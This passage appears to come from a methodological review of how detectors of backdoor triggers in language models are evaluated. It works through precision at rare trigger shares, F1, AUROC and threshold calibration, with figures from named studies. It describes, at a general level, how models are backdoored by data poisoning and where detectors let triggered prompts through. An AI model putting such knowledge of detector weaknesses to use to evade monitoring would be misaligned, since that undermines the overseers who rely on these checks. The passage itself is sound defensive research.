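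Precision on a balanced set says little about precision in use, but anyone who knows recall and the false positive rate can calculate it for any trigger share. Let N be the number of prompts, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The detector receives πN triggered prompts and flags πN · R of them. It also receives (1 − π)N benign prompts and flags (1 − π)N · F of those. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels:

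precision = π · R / (π · R + (1 − π) · F)

Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives the same relation in a form that is easier to use in one's head:

correct alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) · R / F

On SIQA, ConfGuard averages 99.43% recall and a 1.65% false positive rate over five backdoors, so R / F is about 60. On a balanced set, π / (1 − π) is 1, so the detector raises about 60 correct alarms for every false one, and its precision is 98%. If one prompt in 1,000 is triggered, π / (1 − π) is 1/999, so the detector raises about 17 false alarms for every correct one, and its precision falls to about 6%.

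F1 can also be written in terms of the same quantities:

F1 = 2π · R / (π · (1 + R) + (1 − π) · F)

The table applies both formulas to a million prompts, assuming that the two SIQA rates stay the same.

| Trigger share | Triggered prompts caught | Triggered prompts missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 497,150 | 2,850 | 8,250 | 98% | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10 | 99,430 | 570 | 14,850 | 87% | 0.93 |
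| 1 in 100 | 9,943 | 57 | 16,335 | 38% | 0.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 994 | 6 | 16,484 | 6% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1 | 16,498 | 0.6% | 0.01 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes in the lower rows because nearly all of the prompts are already benign. Precision falls sharply because there are fewer triggered prompts to catch. When one prompt in 1,000 is triggered, a reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 290 hours.

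Whether a precision of 6% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant can delete a database, having a person read 17 harmless requests for each real attack may well be worthwhile. If the service blocks flagged prompts automatically, it rejects about one in 60 ordinary requests, which most users would not tolerate.

The SIQA averages are also fairly favourable to ConfGuard. On UltraChat, which is closer to what a chatbot receives, ConfGuard averages 99.30% recall and a 5.27% false positive rate for the same model. If one prompt in 1,000 is triggered, that means about 53,000 false alarms per million prompts and a precision of 2%. The five false positive rates behind the 1.65% average also vary widely between backdoors, from 0.09% to 7.29%, which gives precisions from 53% down to 1% at the same trigger share.

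The false positive rate has much more influence on precision than recall does when triggers are rare. Raising ConfGuard's recall from 99.43% to 100% would move its precision at one in 1,000 from 5.69% to 5.72%. Halving its false positive rate would raise precision to nearly 11%. Solving the formula for F gives the false positive rate that a desired precision requires:

F = π / (1 − π) · R · (1 − precision) / precision

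If one prompt in 1,000 is triggered, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real, and about 0.011% for nine in ten to be real. By the rule of three, demonstrating the lower rate takes about 27,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, far more than any of the detector studies discussed so far used.

The weak point in these calculations is the trigger share, which operators rarely know and which depends on the kind of backdoor. If the trigger is a politician's name, ordinary users could type it in a steady fraction of conversations, possibly more than one in 1,000. A made-up word known only to the attacker may not appear for months and then appear many times in an afternoon. The trigger share averaged over the year would be tiny, but precision during that afternoon could be high.

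Detector tests normally use a model that the tester knows is backdoored. Suppose instead that only one model in 100 has a backdoor, that one prompt in 1,000 to such a model is triggered, and that ConfGuard has the same false positive rate on clean models. Across all the models, one prompt in 100,000 is triggered, and only about 6 alarms in 10,000 are real. An operator who has other reasons to suspect a particular model can reasonably give its alarms more weight.

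### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that when real attacks are rare, even an accurate alarm system can be almost unusable. The fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while overlooking how rare the condition is. His introductory example is a disease that one person in 10,000 has, and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

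Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and about 58% if it caught 70%. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. His formula for the share of alarms that are real is the precision formula above, with intrusions in place of triggered prompts.

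He chose one in 100,000 as the required rate partly because studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that staff stop trusting a warning device well before half of its alarms are false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on computer intrusions. Staff trust matters less for a detector that blocks prompts without human review, although false alarms then harm the users whose prompts it blocks.

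Axelsson compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He also doubted one of the more favourable tests, a large evaluation for the US military research agency DARPA. Detection rates in that test fell sharply on attacks that were not in the training data, but false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not increase because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar but harmless activity. A prompt-level test that takes its calibration and test prompts from one source has the same weakness.

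He also considered events that raise no alarm. In his network, nearly all of these are harmless whatever the detector's recall, because nearly all events are harmless. The same is true of prompts, so a high share of benign prompts among those a detector passes is little evidence that it works.

### Concept detectors on balanced and 1%-positive sets

Few backdoor studies report results at more than one share of triggered prompts, but a related task, deciding whether a passage of text contains a given concept, offers a useful comparison. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested about a dozen methods for this task on 500 concepts, using the internal activity of two Gemma 2 models from Google. Most of the methods score each token in a passage and average those scores to get a score for the passage. Each concept had about 72 test passages, half of which contained it. The researchers then added 3,600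 passages without the concept, so that about 1% of the set was positive, and recalculated F1.

Zhong and Raghunathan cite two of the results as evidence that methods based on a model's internal activity struggle with rare anomalies. F1 fell from 0.702 on the balanced set to 0.239 on the 1% set for a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For principal component analysis (PCA), it fell from 0.695 to 0.038. These figures are correct, but they come from a single layer of the larger model, where both methods had their lowest F1 on the 1% set. Across all four model-and-layer combinations, F1 on the 1% sets ranged from 0.24 to 0.32 for the sparse autoencoder and from 0.04 to 0.16 for PCA.

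The table gives results for that same layer, with the AUROC that *AxBench* reports for each method. DiffMean subtracts the average activity on passages without the concept from the average activity on passages with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a direction that can detect a concept and steer the model towards it.

| Method | F1, balanced | F1, about 1% positive | AUROC |
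|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.939 | 0.789 | 0.966 |
| DiffMean | 0.921 | 0.750 | 0.955 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.702 | 0.239 | 0.631 |
| PCA | 0.695 | 0.038 | 0.559 |
| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The bottom row explains most of PCA's results. PCA was barely better than useless on both sets, although its F1 of 0.695 on the balanced set makes this hard to see. Flagging every passage in that set would have scored 0.667. Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its highest F1, and a threshold low enough to flag every passage was always available, so no method could have scored much below 0.667.

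F1 also fell for the better methods on the unbalanced set, although they remained far ahead. Given how F1 is calculated, adding negatives should lower it for any detector that raises some false alarms, so the fall alone doesn't show that a method is bad at finding rare things. PCA failed for a different reason in Zhong and Raghunathan's test with ten triggered prompts. Wu and colleagues added the extra negative passages only for the evaluation, so the methods had learned from the same data for both sets.

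The figures also don't show how good sparse autoencoders could be as detectors. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to select the autoencoder's features, its AUROC on this layer rose from 0.631 to 0.924, so poor feature selection was evidently a large part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the benchmark's negative conclusion with a better way to select and label features, but their results concern steering a model's output and don't change the detection scores.

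### Undefined and pooled scores

Precision is undefined when a detector flags nothing, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happened in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, an August 2026 paper by Hasan and Hossain. They fine-tuned six open models to answer prompts such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack category, then tried to expose the backdoors by "self-feeding", or using each reply as the next prompt. Each chain began with one of 20 ordinary prompts, such as "How do I make coffee?", and ran for at most ten steps. A chain counted as a detection if the name of an attack category appeared.

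The researchers ran the same 20 chains on each of the six clean base models, for 240 chains in total. A chain was a positive case if its model was backdoored, even though none of the opening prompts contained a trigger. The study therefore tested whether a model was backdoored but scored each chain separately.

| Model | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
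| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 19 | 2 | 18 | 33% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Mistral | 7 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 35% | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | undefined | 0% | undefined |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |
| All six | 23 | 97 | 2 | 118 | 92% | 19% | 0.32 |

The chains worked because 80% of the user's messages in the fine-tuning data were trigger prompts, so when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it often wrote a trigger itself. On Mistral, the chain that began with coffee had produced a request for an API key by step 8, and the backdoor fired at step 9. Hasan and Hossain point out that realistic attacks poison only 1% to 3% of the data, and that recall could be much lower then.

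Both false alarms came from the keyword check. "Surveillance" was one of the attack categories, and the clean Llama model mentioned surveillance cameras in one chain and an AI with surveillance systems in another, which was a science-fiction story.

Gemma-3's precision is undefined because it raised no alarms, correct or false. Hasan and Hossain mark its F1 as undefined too, which is right if F1 is calculated from precision and recall. The formula that uses counts instead gives 0 / (0 + 0 + 20) = 0. Either convention is defensible, but the choice affects any average. Mean precision is 87% over the five models for which it is defined. Entering 0 for Gemma-3 lowers the mean to 72%, and entering 100%, on the grounds that it had no false alarms, raises it to 89%.

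The study's headline precision of 92% pools the alarms from all the models, 23 of which were correct out of 25. Pooling avoids the undefined value but gives the most weight to the models with the most alarms. Qwen-3 and Mistral account for 17 of the 25, while Gemma-3, on which the method failed completely, has no effect on the pooled precision. Precision can also be high on very little evidence. Repeating the same prompt caught one of the 120 backdoored cases with no false alarms, which gives a precision of 100% and an F1 of 0.02.

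The pooled F1 of 0.32 is less than half of what flagging everything would score on these 240 chains, but this doesn't show that self-feeding is worse. A person checking a downloaded model needs only one of its 20 chains to succeed, and at least one did for five of the six backdoored models. F1 gives a chain that misses a backdoor the same weight as a false positive, although the miss hardly matters if another chain exposes the model.

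The false alarm rate also depends on the unit counted. The same two false alarms are 0.17% of the 1,185 steps on clean models and 1.7% of the 120 chains, and they affect one clean model out of six. Hasan and Hossain summarise their method as finding backdoors in five of six models at 92% pooled precision, which combines a rate per model with a precision per chain. Counted by model, the method raises five correct alarms and one false one, so its precision is 83%, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 97%.

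The researchers also found that stopping the chains after four steps would have caught the same five models and avoided both false alarms. Recall per chain drops to 11% and F1 to 0.20, but the shorter chains still look better for checking a model, and they take less computation. However, the researchers already knew that the false alarms came at steps 6 and 7 when they examined a shorter limit, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on models that weren't used to choose the limit.

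### What AUROC adds and hides

The scores above describe a detector at a single threshold, while AUROC summarises its behaviour across all thresholds. Lowering the threshold flags more prompts, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. The area under this curve is the AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

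AUROC doesn't depend on the trigger share or the choice of threshold, and a useless detector always gets 0.5. PCA's weakness in AxBench was therefore visible in its AUROC but not in its balanced F1, and the same can be true of the perplexity baseline on SIQA. If only one threshold is available, the area under straight lines drawn from the two ends of the curve to that point is (1 + R − F) / 2, where R is recall and F is the false positive rate. For the baseline, this is 0.51. For a detector like Chain-of-Scrutiny, which gives a yes or no without a score, this is the only AUROC that can be calculated, and it contains no more information than recall and the false positive rate.

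A real ROC curve has the opposite problem, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Half of the area comes from false positive rates above 50%. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A gives 90% of triggered prompts a higher score than any benign prompt, and scores the other 10% no differently from benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95.
- Detector B gives 5% of benign prompts a higher score than any triggered prompt, and gives every triggered prompt a higher score than the other 95%. Its AUROC is also 0.95.

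In a set of a million prompts, of which 1,000 are triggered, detector A can catch 900 with no false alarms. Detector B cannot catch any until it has flagged nearly 50,000 benign prompts, so its precision never exceeds 2%. An operator would choose A, even though the two detectors have the same AUROC. A small group of benign prompts that score higher than the triggered ones is enough to cause B's low precision, but it barely affects the AUROC.

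Axelsson dealt with this by cutting off his two ROC plots at false alarm rates of 5% and 0.01%, because the part that mattered would have been too narrow to see on a full-width plot. A logarithmic axis for the false positive rate also makes that part visible, without hiding the rest of the curve.

Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall across thresholds. This area puts more emphasis on the highest-scoring prompts, so it would separate A from B when triggers are rare. Like precision, it depends on the share of triggered prompts. Random scores give an area of about 0.5 on a balanced set and about 0.001 with one triggered prompt in 1,000, so values from tests with different mixes are not comparable.

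### Which scores to report

The most useful result a study can publish is the table of four counts for each backdoor and each source of benign prompts, because readers can calculate any single-threshold score from it. Recall and the false positive rate should come next. They are the only two of the four scores that don't depend on the share of triggered prompts in the test, so readers can apply them to a different share if the prompts themselves are similar. Neither means much without the other, as the perplexity baseline's 99% recall shows.

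A report should state precision only alongside the share of prompts that contain the trigger. Since nobody knows the real share, I would report precision for at least one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. I would also give the number of false alarms per million prompts, which is easier to picture than a percentage and can be used directly in staffing decisions. Precision on the balanced test set can be left out, because no operator will see that figure in practice.

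F1 is hard to recommend as a main score for this task. It depends on the share of triggered prompts, as precision does, and it weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, which operators rarely do. If a study needs F1 for comparison with earlier work, the same table should include the F1 of a detector that flags every prompt. AUROC works well for comparing suspicion scores before a threshold is chosen, but it should be reported with recall at a false positive rate low enough for practical use, such as 0.1%, if the test has enough benign prompts to measure that.

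When a detector flags nothing, the table should list its precision as undefined and show the counts. A report that averages results over several backdoors or models should state whether it pools the counts or averages the scores, and how it handles undefined values.

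## Setting thresholds so that detectors are compared at the same false positive rate

Changing a detector's threshold changes both its recall and its false positive rate. The table gives invented scores for two detectors, each tested on ten triggered and ten benign prompts. The detectors use different scales, as real ones do, and each flags any prompt that scores above its threshold.

| | Scores of triggered prompts | Scores of benign prompts | Default threshold |
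|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 96, 91, 88, 83, 79, 72, 64, 55, 41, 30 | 76, 68, 47, 39, 33, 28, 22, 17, 11, 6 | 35 |
| Detector B | 9.4, 8.8, 8.1, 7.6, 7.2, 6.9, 6.1, 5.5, 5.2, 2.6 | 5.8, 4.6, 3.9, 3.1, 2.4, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 0.3 | 7 |

Counting the scores above various thresholds gives these rates:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A at 85 | 30% | 0% |
| A at 70 | 60% | 10% |
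| A at 50 | 80% | 20% |
| A at 35 (default) | 90% | 40% |
| B at 7 (default) | 50% | 0% |
| B at 5 | 90% | 10% |
| B at 2.5 | 100% | 40% |

At the default thresholds, detector A has higher recall and detector B has fewer false alarms. These results don't show which is better, because the difference could come entirely from where their designers set the thresholds. When both thresholds are set to give one false alarm in ten benign prompts, B catches 90% of the triggered prompts and A catches 60%. A different set of scores could have produced the same default results, but with A catching more triggered prompts than B at this matched false positive rate.

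ConfGuard has a fixed default threshold, a run of more than ten tokens with probabilities above 0.99, so its false positive rate depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues tested it on backdoors with three different target texts, average recall was above 98% and the false positive rate was below 8% "in most cases", so the rate could still vary considerably. The default may also fail completely on another kind of model. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested ConfGuard on models that write an answer's words in parallel, and had to replace the cutoff because benign answers could already reach it.

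### Calibrating on benign prompts

The usual remedy is to choose a false positive rate, such as 5%, and find the threshold that produces it for each detector.

1. Run the detector on a calibration set of benign prompts and record the scores.
2. Take the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. With 100 prompts, this is roughly the fifth-highest score.
3. Run the detector on fresh benign prompts with the threshold fixed. The share it flags is the measured false positive rate.
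4. Run it on the triggered prompts with the same threshold to get recall.

Setting the threshold requires no triggered prompts, so a defender who knows nothing about the trigger can do it. The 5% is a nominal rate, meaning the one the tester aimed for. Checking it on the calibration set would be pointless because the tester chose the threshold so that about 5% of those prompts score above it.

How far the measured rate is likely to fall from the nominal one depends mainly on the size of the calibration set. Suppose the threshold is the k-th highest of n calibration scores, and a new benign prompt comes from the same source. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the prompt if it lands in the top k places, so

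expected false positive rate = k / (n + 1)

This is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. A particular set may contain unusually high or low scores, which shift the threshold and therefore the false positive rate. Across these sets, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, from which the last column below is calculated.

| Calibration prompts | Threshold | Expected false positive rate | Range that contains the actual rate for 95% of calibration sets |
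|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3rd-highest score | 5.9% | 1.3% to 13.7% |
| 100 | 5th-highest score | 5.0% | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 256 | 13th-highest score | 5.1% | 2.7% to 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th-highest score | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.4% |

Two detectors calibrated on separate sets of 50 prompts could therefore have actual rates of 2% and 12%, although both are nominally at 5%. Using the same calibration prompts for every detector reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a prompt that scores unusually high on one detector may score normally on another. The lowest rate the tester can aim for is 1 / (n + 1), which is the expected rate when the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration prompts.

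A larger calibration set mainly makes the false positive rate more predictable and does not necessarily raise recall. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* tests this with INERTIAGUARD, a detector that examines a model's written reasoning. The researchers calibrated it on 20, 30, 50 and 100 benign examples and tested it each time on the same 100 items. Recall at a nominal 5% false positive rate was high with a few dozen examples and did not improve with more.

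A small change to the percentile rule keeps the expected false positive rate from exceeding the target. Split-conformal calibration sets k to the target rate times n + 1, rounded down. For a 5% target and 50 prompts, 0.05 × 51 is 2.55, so k is 2 and the expected rate is 3.9%. *IDEA* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies this rule to its own detector and to every detector it compares against. None of the six earlier detectors it lists had such a bound on the expected rate as originally published.

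### Groundedness Drift and its rivals at a nominal 5%

Liu and Zou used a common false positive budget of 5% in their August 2026 study of Groundedness Drift, the detector that checks whether a classifier's explanation is grounded in the text it classified. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on five data sets. Two contain film reviews labelled positive or negative (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes), and the others cover question types (TREC), toxic comments (Jigsaw) and news topics (AG News). For each data set, they planted four types of backdoor (BadNets, AddSent, EP and SOS) by poisoning 10% of the training examples. With three random seeds, this gave 120 backdoored models.

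Each run used 256 benign prompts for calibration, another 200 benign prompts for testing, and 300 triggered prompts. The backdoors had attack success rates of at least 98.7%, so it makes little difference here whether a tester counts all triggered prompts or only those that activated the backdoor.

Groundedness Drift has a separate threshold for each label that the model predicts:

τ(y) = 95th percentile of the drift scores of calibration prompts to which the model gave label y

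This is because explanations may be less grounded for some labels than for others, even without a backdoor. Suppose explanations of "sports" tend to repeat names from the article, while explanations of "world news" use more general words. A single threshold might then flag 1% of benign sports articles and 9% of benign world news, for an overall rate near 5%. With separate thresholds, the target is 5% in each group. Prompts are grouped by predicted label because the defender doesn't know the correct one, and a calibration prompt that the model misclassifies stays in its predicted label's group.

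The drawback of setting a separate threshold for each label is that each threshold is based on fewer prompts. If the labels are four equally common news topics, 256 calibration prompts leave 64 for each. Liu and Zou use a threshold based on all the labels together when a label has fewer than four calibration prompts, but four is a very low minimum. Even if the detector flags only scores above the highest of the four, the expected false positive rate is 1 in 5.

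The next table averages the published results for Qwen over the 20 combinations of data set and attack type. Residual attack success measures how often triggered prompts succeed despite the detector.

| Detector | AUROC | Residual attack success | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | 0.98 | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| ONION | 0.72 | 73.8% | 5.0% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny, adapted to classifiers | 0.52 | 91.4% | 1.1% |
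| BBCaL, adapted to text | 0.32 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Groundedness Drift performs far better than its rivals, and about two-thirds of its 3.7% comes from one weak combination, SOS on AG News. On Mistral, its residual attack success was at most 1.4% in every combination. Liu and Zou also tried three other prompts for eliciting reasoning, and for each combination they reported whichever let the fewest attacks through. Reporting the best result favours the rivals, but on Qwen at least 66% of attacks still succeeded. The attackers in these tests did not train the model's explanations to evade the detector.

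BBCaL's false positive rate is zero because of tied scores, so it isn't evidence that the detector rarely mistakes benign prompts for triggered ones. The scores take only a few distinct values, and many prompts share the same one. If, for example, 30 of the 200 benign prompts have the highest possible score, 1.0, then the 95th percentile is also 1.0. Since Liu and Zou flag only scores strictly above the threshold, the detector flags nothing. Flagging scores equal to the threshold as well would give a false positive rate of 15%, so no threshold gives 5%.

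A tester can avoid this by flagging tied prompts at random. In the example, giving each prompt that scores 1.0 a one-in-three chance of being flagged produces an expected false positive rate of 5%, and applying the same rule to the triggered prompts gives a recall that can be compared with ONION's. Without random flagging, the comparison was between BBCaL at a false positive rate of 0% and ONION at 5%.

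BBCaL would have done badly even without the strict cutoff, because its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, averages 0.32. A value below 0.5 means that benign prompts tend to get higher suspicion scores than triggered ones. With AddSent on AG News, the AUROC was only 0.075, so reversing the scores would have raised it to 0.925. The adapted score evidently contained information about the trigger but ranked the prompts in the wrong order. A defender without triggered prompts couldn't have discovered this, so the poor result is valid for the detector as tested, but it is weaker evidence about whether the underlying idea could work on text.

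Liu and Zou set the rival methods' cutoffs using the scores of the 200 benign test prompts. This allows each method a similar number of false alarms, which makes the comparison of scores fairer. ONION's scores rarely tie, so it flagged exactly 10 of the 200 prompts in run after run. That 5.0% rate is not evidence that ONION would stay near 5% on new prompts. An operator also can't choose a threshold this way, because it requires knowing which incoming prompts are benign. Liu and Zou therefore call the comparison a diagnostic and do not present it as a way to deploy the rivals.

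The measured false positive rate for Groundedness Drift was at most 3.7% in all 40 combinations, which they take as evidence that it doesn't succeed by rejecting everything. It is less clear how well this tests the calibration. In the main text, they write that their own thresholds came from the 256 calibration prompts, but an appendix describes thresholds chosen on the test scores for every detector. If the appendix is right, the rate could not have exceeded 5%. Apart from the problem of ties, choosing thresholds on the test scores could only have helped the other detectors, so the ranking holds in either case.

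A smaller experiment better shows how well calibration works. Liu and Zou had some of the Qwen models write five randomly varied explanations per prompt, combined the drift scores in several ways, and recalibrated each version on the 256 prompts. The measured false positive rates were between 3.0% and 7.0%, close to what the formula above predicts for a calibration set of that size.

### UNMASK at a nominal 5%

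UNMASK (Wang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) uses a much smaller calibration set. It works on masked diffusion models, which can predict a hidden token anywhere in a text. It gives every token in the prompt a score with two factors.

The first factor, influence, measures how much the model's initial predictions for the answer change when UNMASK hides the token. It is the average change over the five answer positions that change most. The other factor, independence, measures how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the token:

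independence = m / (m + c)

c is the probability that the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is hidden. If the context raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 9.9%, the word fits well and its independence is 0.01. If the context lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.01%, independence is 0.91. UNMASK multiplies each token's influence by its independence and uses the highest token score as the prompt's score. A trigger should score high on both factors. An important word in an ordinary question has a strong influence but usually fits its context, and a misplaced word may have little effect on the answer.

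The researchers tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, 8 with the trigger "sudo" and 32 with rare triggers such as "flummoxed". At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught an average of 99.3% of triggered prompts, compared with 54.8% for the strongest of seven detectors they adapted from other kinds of model. They calculated these recalls directly from the test scores, so the figures are a diagnostic, as are Liu and Zou's cutoffs for rival methods.

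With thresholds calibrated on 50 benign prompts, UNMASK's accuracy on balanced test sets was 94% to 97%, close to the maximum its threshold allowed. Even with perfect recall, accuracy would be about 97%, because the threshold should flag about 6% of the benign prompts, which make up half of each set.

The same calibration produced the false positive rates on clean models mentioned earlier, which range from 5.2% to 7.6% and average 6.3% over eight reported figures. All eight are above the nominal 5%, mostly because of rounding rather than a failure of the detector. Five percent of the 50 calibration scores is 2.5, which the researchers rounded up to 3. Using the third-highest score as the threshold gives an expected false positive rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. The split-conformal rule would have used the second-highest score.

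The false positive rate can differ between kinds of prompt even when the overall rate is near the target. UNMASK takes the maximum over a prompt's tokens, so a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. To check this, the researchers set the threshold on 250 benign coding prompts and tested it on 250 others, over 30 random splits. The overall rate was 4.6%, but it was 2.4% for prompts of up to 50 tokens and 7.0% for those of 61 to 72 tokens. The rate did not keep rising with length. Setting a separate threshold for each length group narrowed the range to 4.5% to 6.6%.

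### A guarantee on the share of benign prompts rejected

Calibration by percentile controls the false positive rate only on average. An operator might want assurance that the particular threshold in use is safe. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, offer a guarantee of this kind that works with almost any suspicion score. The operator chooses a maximum false positive rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The threshold λ is the score that satisfies

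F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where F̂(λ) is the share of the n calibration scores at or below λ. Without the square root, this would be the ordinary percentile rule. The square root is a safety margin, taken from an inequality that limits how far the distribution of n sampled scores can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a threshold whose false positive rate is no more than α.

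The theorem assumes that calibration prompts and future benign prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, and that scores are continuous, so there are no ties. It also requires α to be larger than the safety margin. When α and δ are both 5%, this takes at least 738 calibration prompts. The 256 in the Groundedness Drift study would be too few, because the margin would be 8.5%.

The guarantee substantially reduces recall because it requires a stricter threshold. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 calibration prompts by default, which gives a margin of 4.3% at δ = 5%. This margin moves the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 99.3rd, so the expected false positive rate is only about 0.8%, well below the 5% the operator was willing to accept.

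Much of this loss arises because the inequality covers every possible threshold at once. For a single threshold, the binomial distribution gives an exact answer. With 256 calibration prompts, setting the threshold at the seventh-highest score keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% with about 97% probability. With only 59 prompts, setting it at the highest score does so with 95% probability. The exact calculation relies on the same assumptions as the inequality, so an operator with limited data would do better to use it.

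Xian and colleagues point out that no comparable guarantee for recall is possible without assumptions about the triggered prompts. A program that flags 4% of prompts at random meets a 5% bound on false positives but is useless as a detector. Their score measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from the average of the benign ones, adjusted for the directions in which benign prompts normally vary. The false positive guarantee holds whether or not this distance is related to backdoors.

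### SAFER's guarantee on the prompts that get through

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, aim to limit missed attacks instead. They call the quantity they control the false acceptance rate, but they describe it in two incompatible ways. In the introduction it is "the proportion of backdoored inputs mistakenly classified as clean", which is 1 minus recall. The formula behind the method and its proof is

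false acceptance rate = expected value of (triggered prompts accepted / all prompts accepted)

with a value of zero if the detector accepts nothing. The denominator is all accepted prompts, whereas the introduction's description would require all triggered prompts. If a detector accepts 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are triggered, the formula gives 2%. If the test had only 25 triggered prompts to begin with, the detector missed 80% of them.

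For a large set of prompts with recall R, false positive rate F and trigger share π, the formula becomes

π · (1 − R) / ( π · (1 − R) + (1 − π) · (1 − F) )

Like precision, it depends on the trigger share. The table shows this for a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| Trigger share | Triggered prompts missed | False acceptance rate by the formula | The same rate if the operator accepts everything |
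|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 13.6% | 60% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Suppose an operator limits the false acceptance rate, the share of accepted prompts that are triggered, to 10%. If one prompt in 1,000 is triggered, accepting every prompt satisfies the limit. The guarantee is useful only when the limit is below the share of all prompts that are triggered. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested a 10% limit with 20% triggered prompts, so their detector had to reject some. They also varied the trigger share for several older detectors. STRIP did little better than chance in these tests, rejecting roughly 15% of triggered prompts and 11% of benign ones. Its false acceptance rate was about 19%, 39% and 59% at trigger shares of 20%, 40% and 60%, almost the same as if it had accepted every prompt.

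SAFER needs a suspicion score from an existing detector, a benign calibration set and a batch of incoming prompts. It then works as follows:

1. Estimate how the scores are distributed among the calibration prompts, ρ_c, and among the incoming prompts, ρ_mix.
2. Estimate the share of incoming prompts that are benign, π_c. To do this, SAFER gives each incoming prompt a value between 0 and 1 according to where its score would rank among the calibration scores, with high values for the least suspicious. About 10% of benign prompts should have a value above 0.9. If 80 of 1,000 incoming prompts do, then roughly 800 of them are benign.
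3. Calculate the probability that each incoming prompt is benign, given its score w: L(w) = π_c · ρ_c(w) / ρ_mix(w).
4. Sort the prompts by L, starting with the most probably benign, and accept as many as possible while the average of 1 − L among the accepted prompts stays at or below the limit.

If six prompts have L values of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, and the limit is 10%, SAFER accepts the first four. The average of 1 − L is 8% for those four and 15% for the first five. The fourth prompt has a 20% chance of being triggered, but the first three bring the average down. Since the method compares prompts within a batch, it needs estimates from recent traffic to classify a single prompt as it arrives.

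The proof assumes that incoming benign prompts have the same distribution as the calibration prompts and that the score distributions are smooth and bounded. It also assumes that no triggered prompt ever ranks among the least suspicious, above the cutoff in step 2. This last assumption is strong because it rules out triggered prompts that look entirely normal to the detector, which an attacker would try to produce. If such prompts exist, SAFER overestimates the benign share and may accept too much. Xian and colleagues' guarantee requires no assumption about triggered prompts.

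Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem allows the false acceptance rate to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set and the batch grow. In the smoothest case the theorem covers, halving this excess takes more than 16 times as many prompts. The formula for the excess also contains unknown constants, so the theorem gives no numerical bound on the rate for a test of any particular size, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

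In experiments on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, the false positive rate exceeded the 10% limit in 13 of 48 cases, but only slightly, never rising above 11.7%. The experiments covered two suspicion scores, three data sets and four attack types, and each result was the average of ten repetitions.

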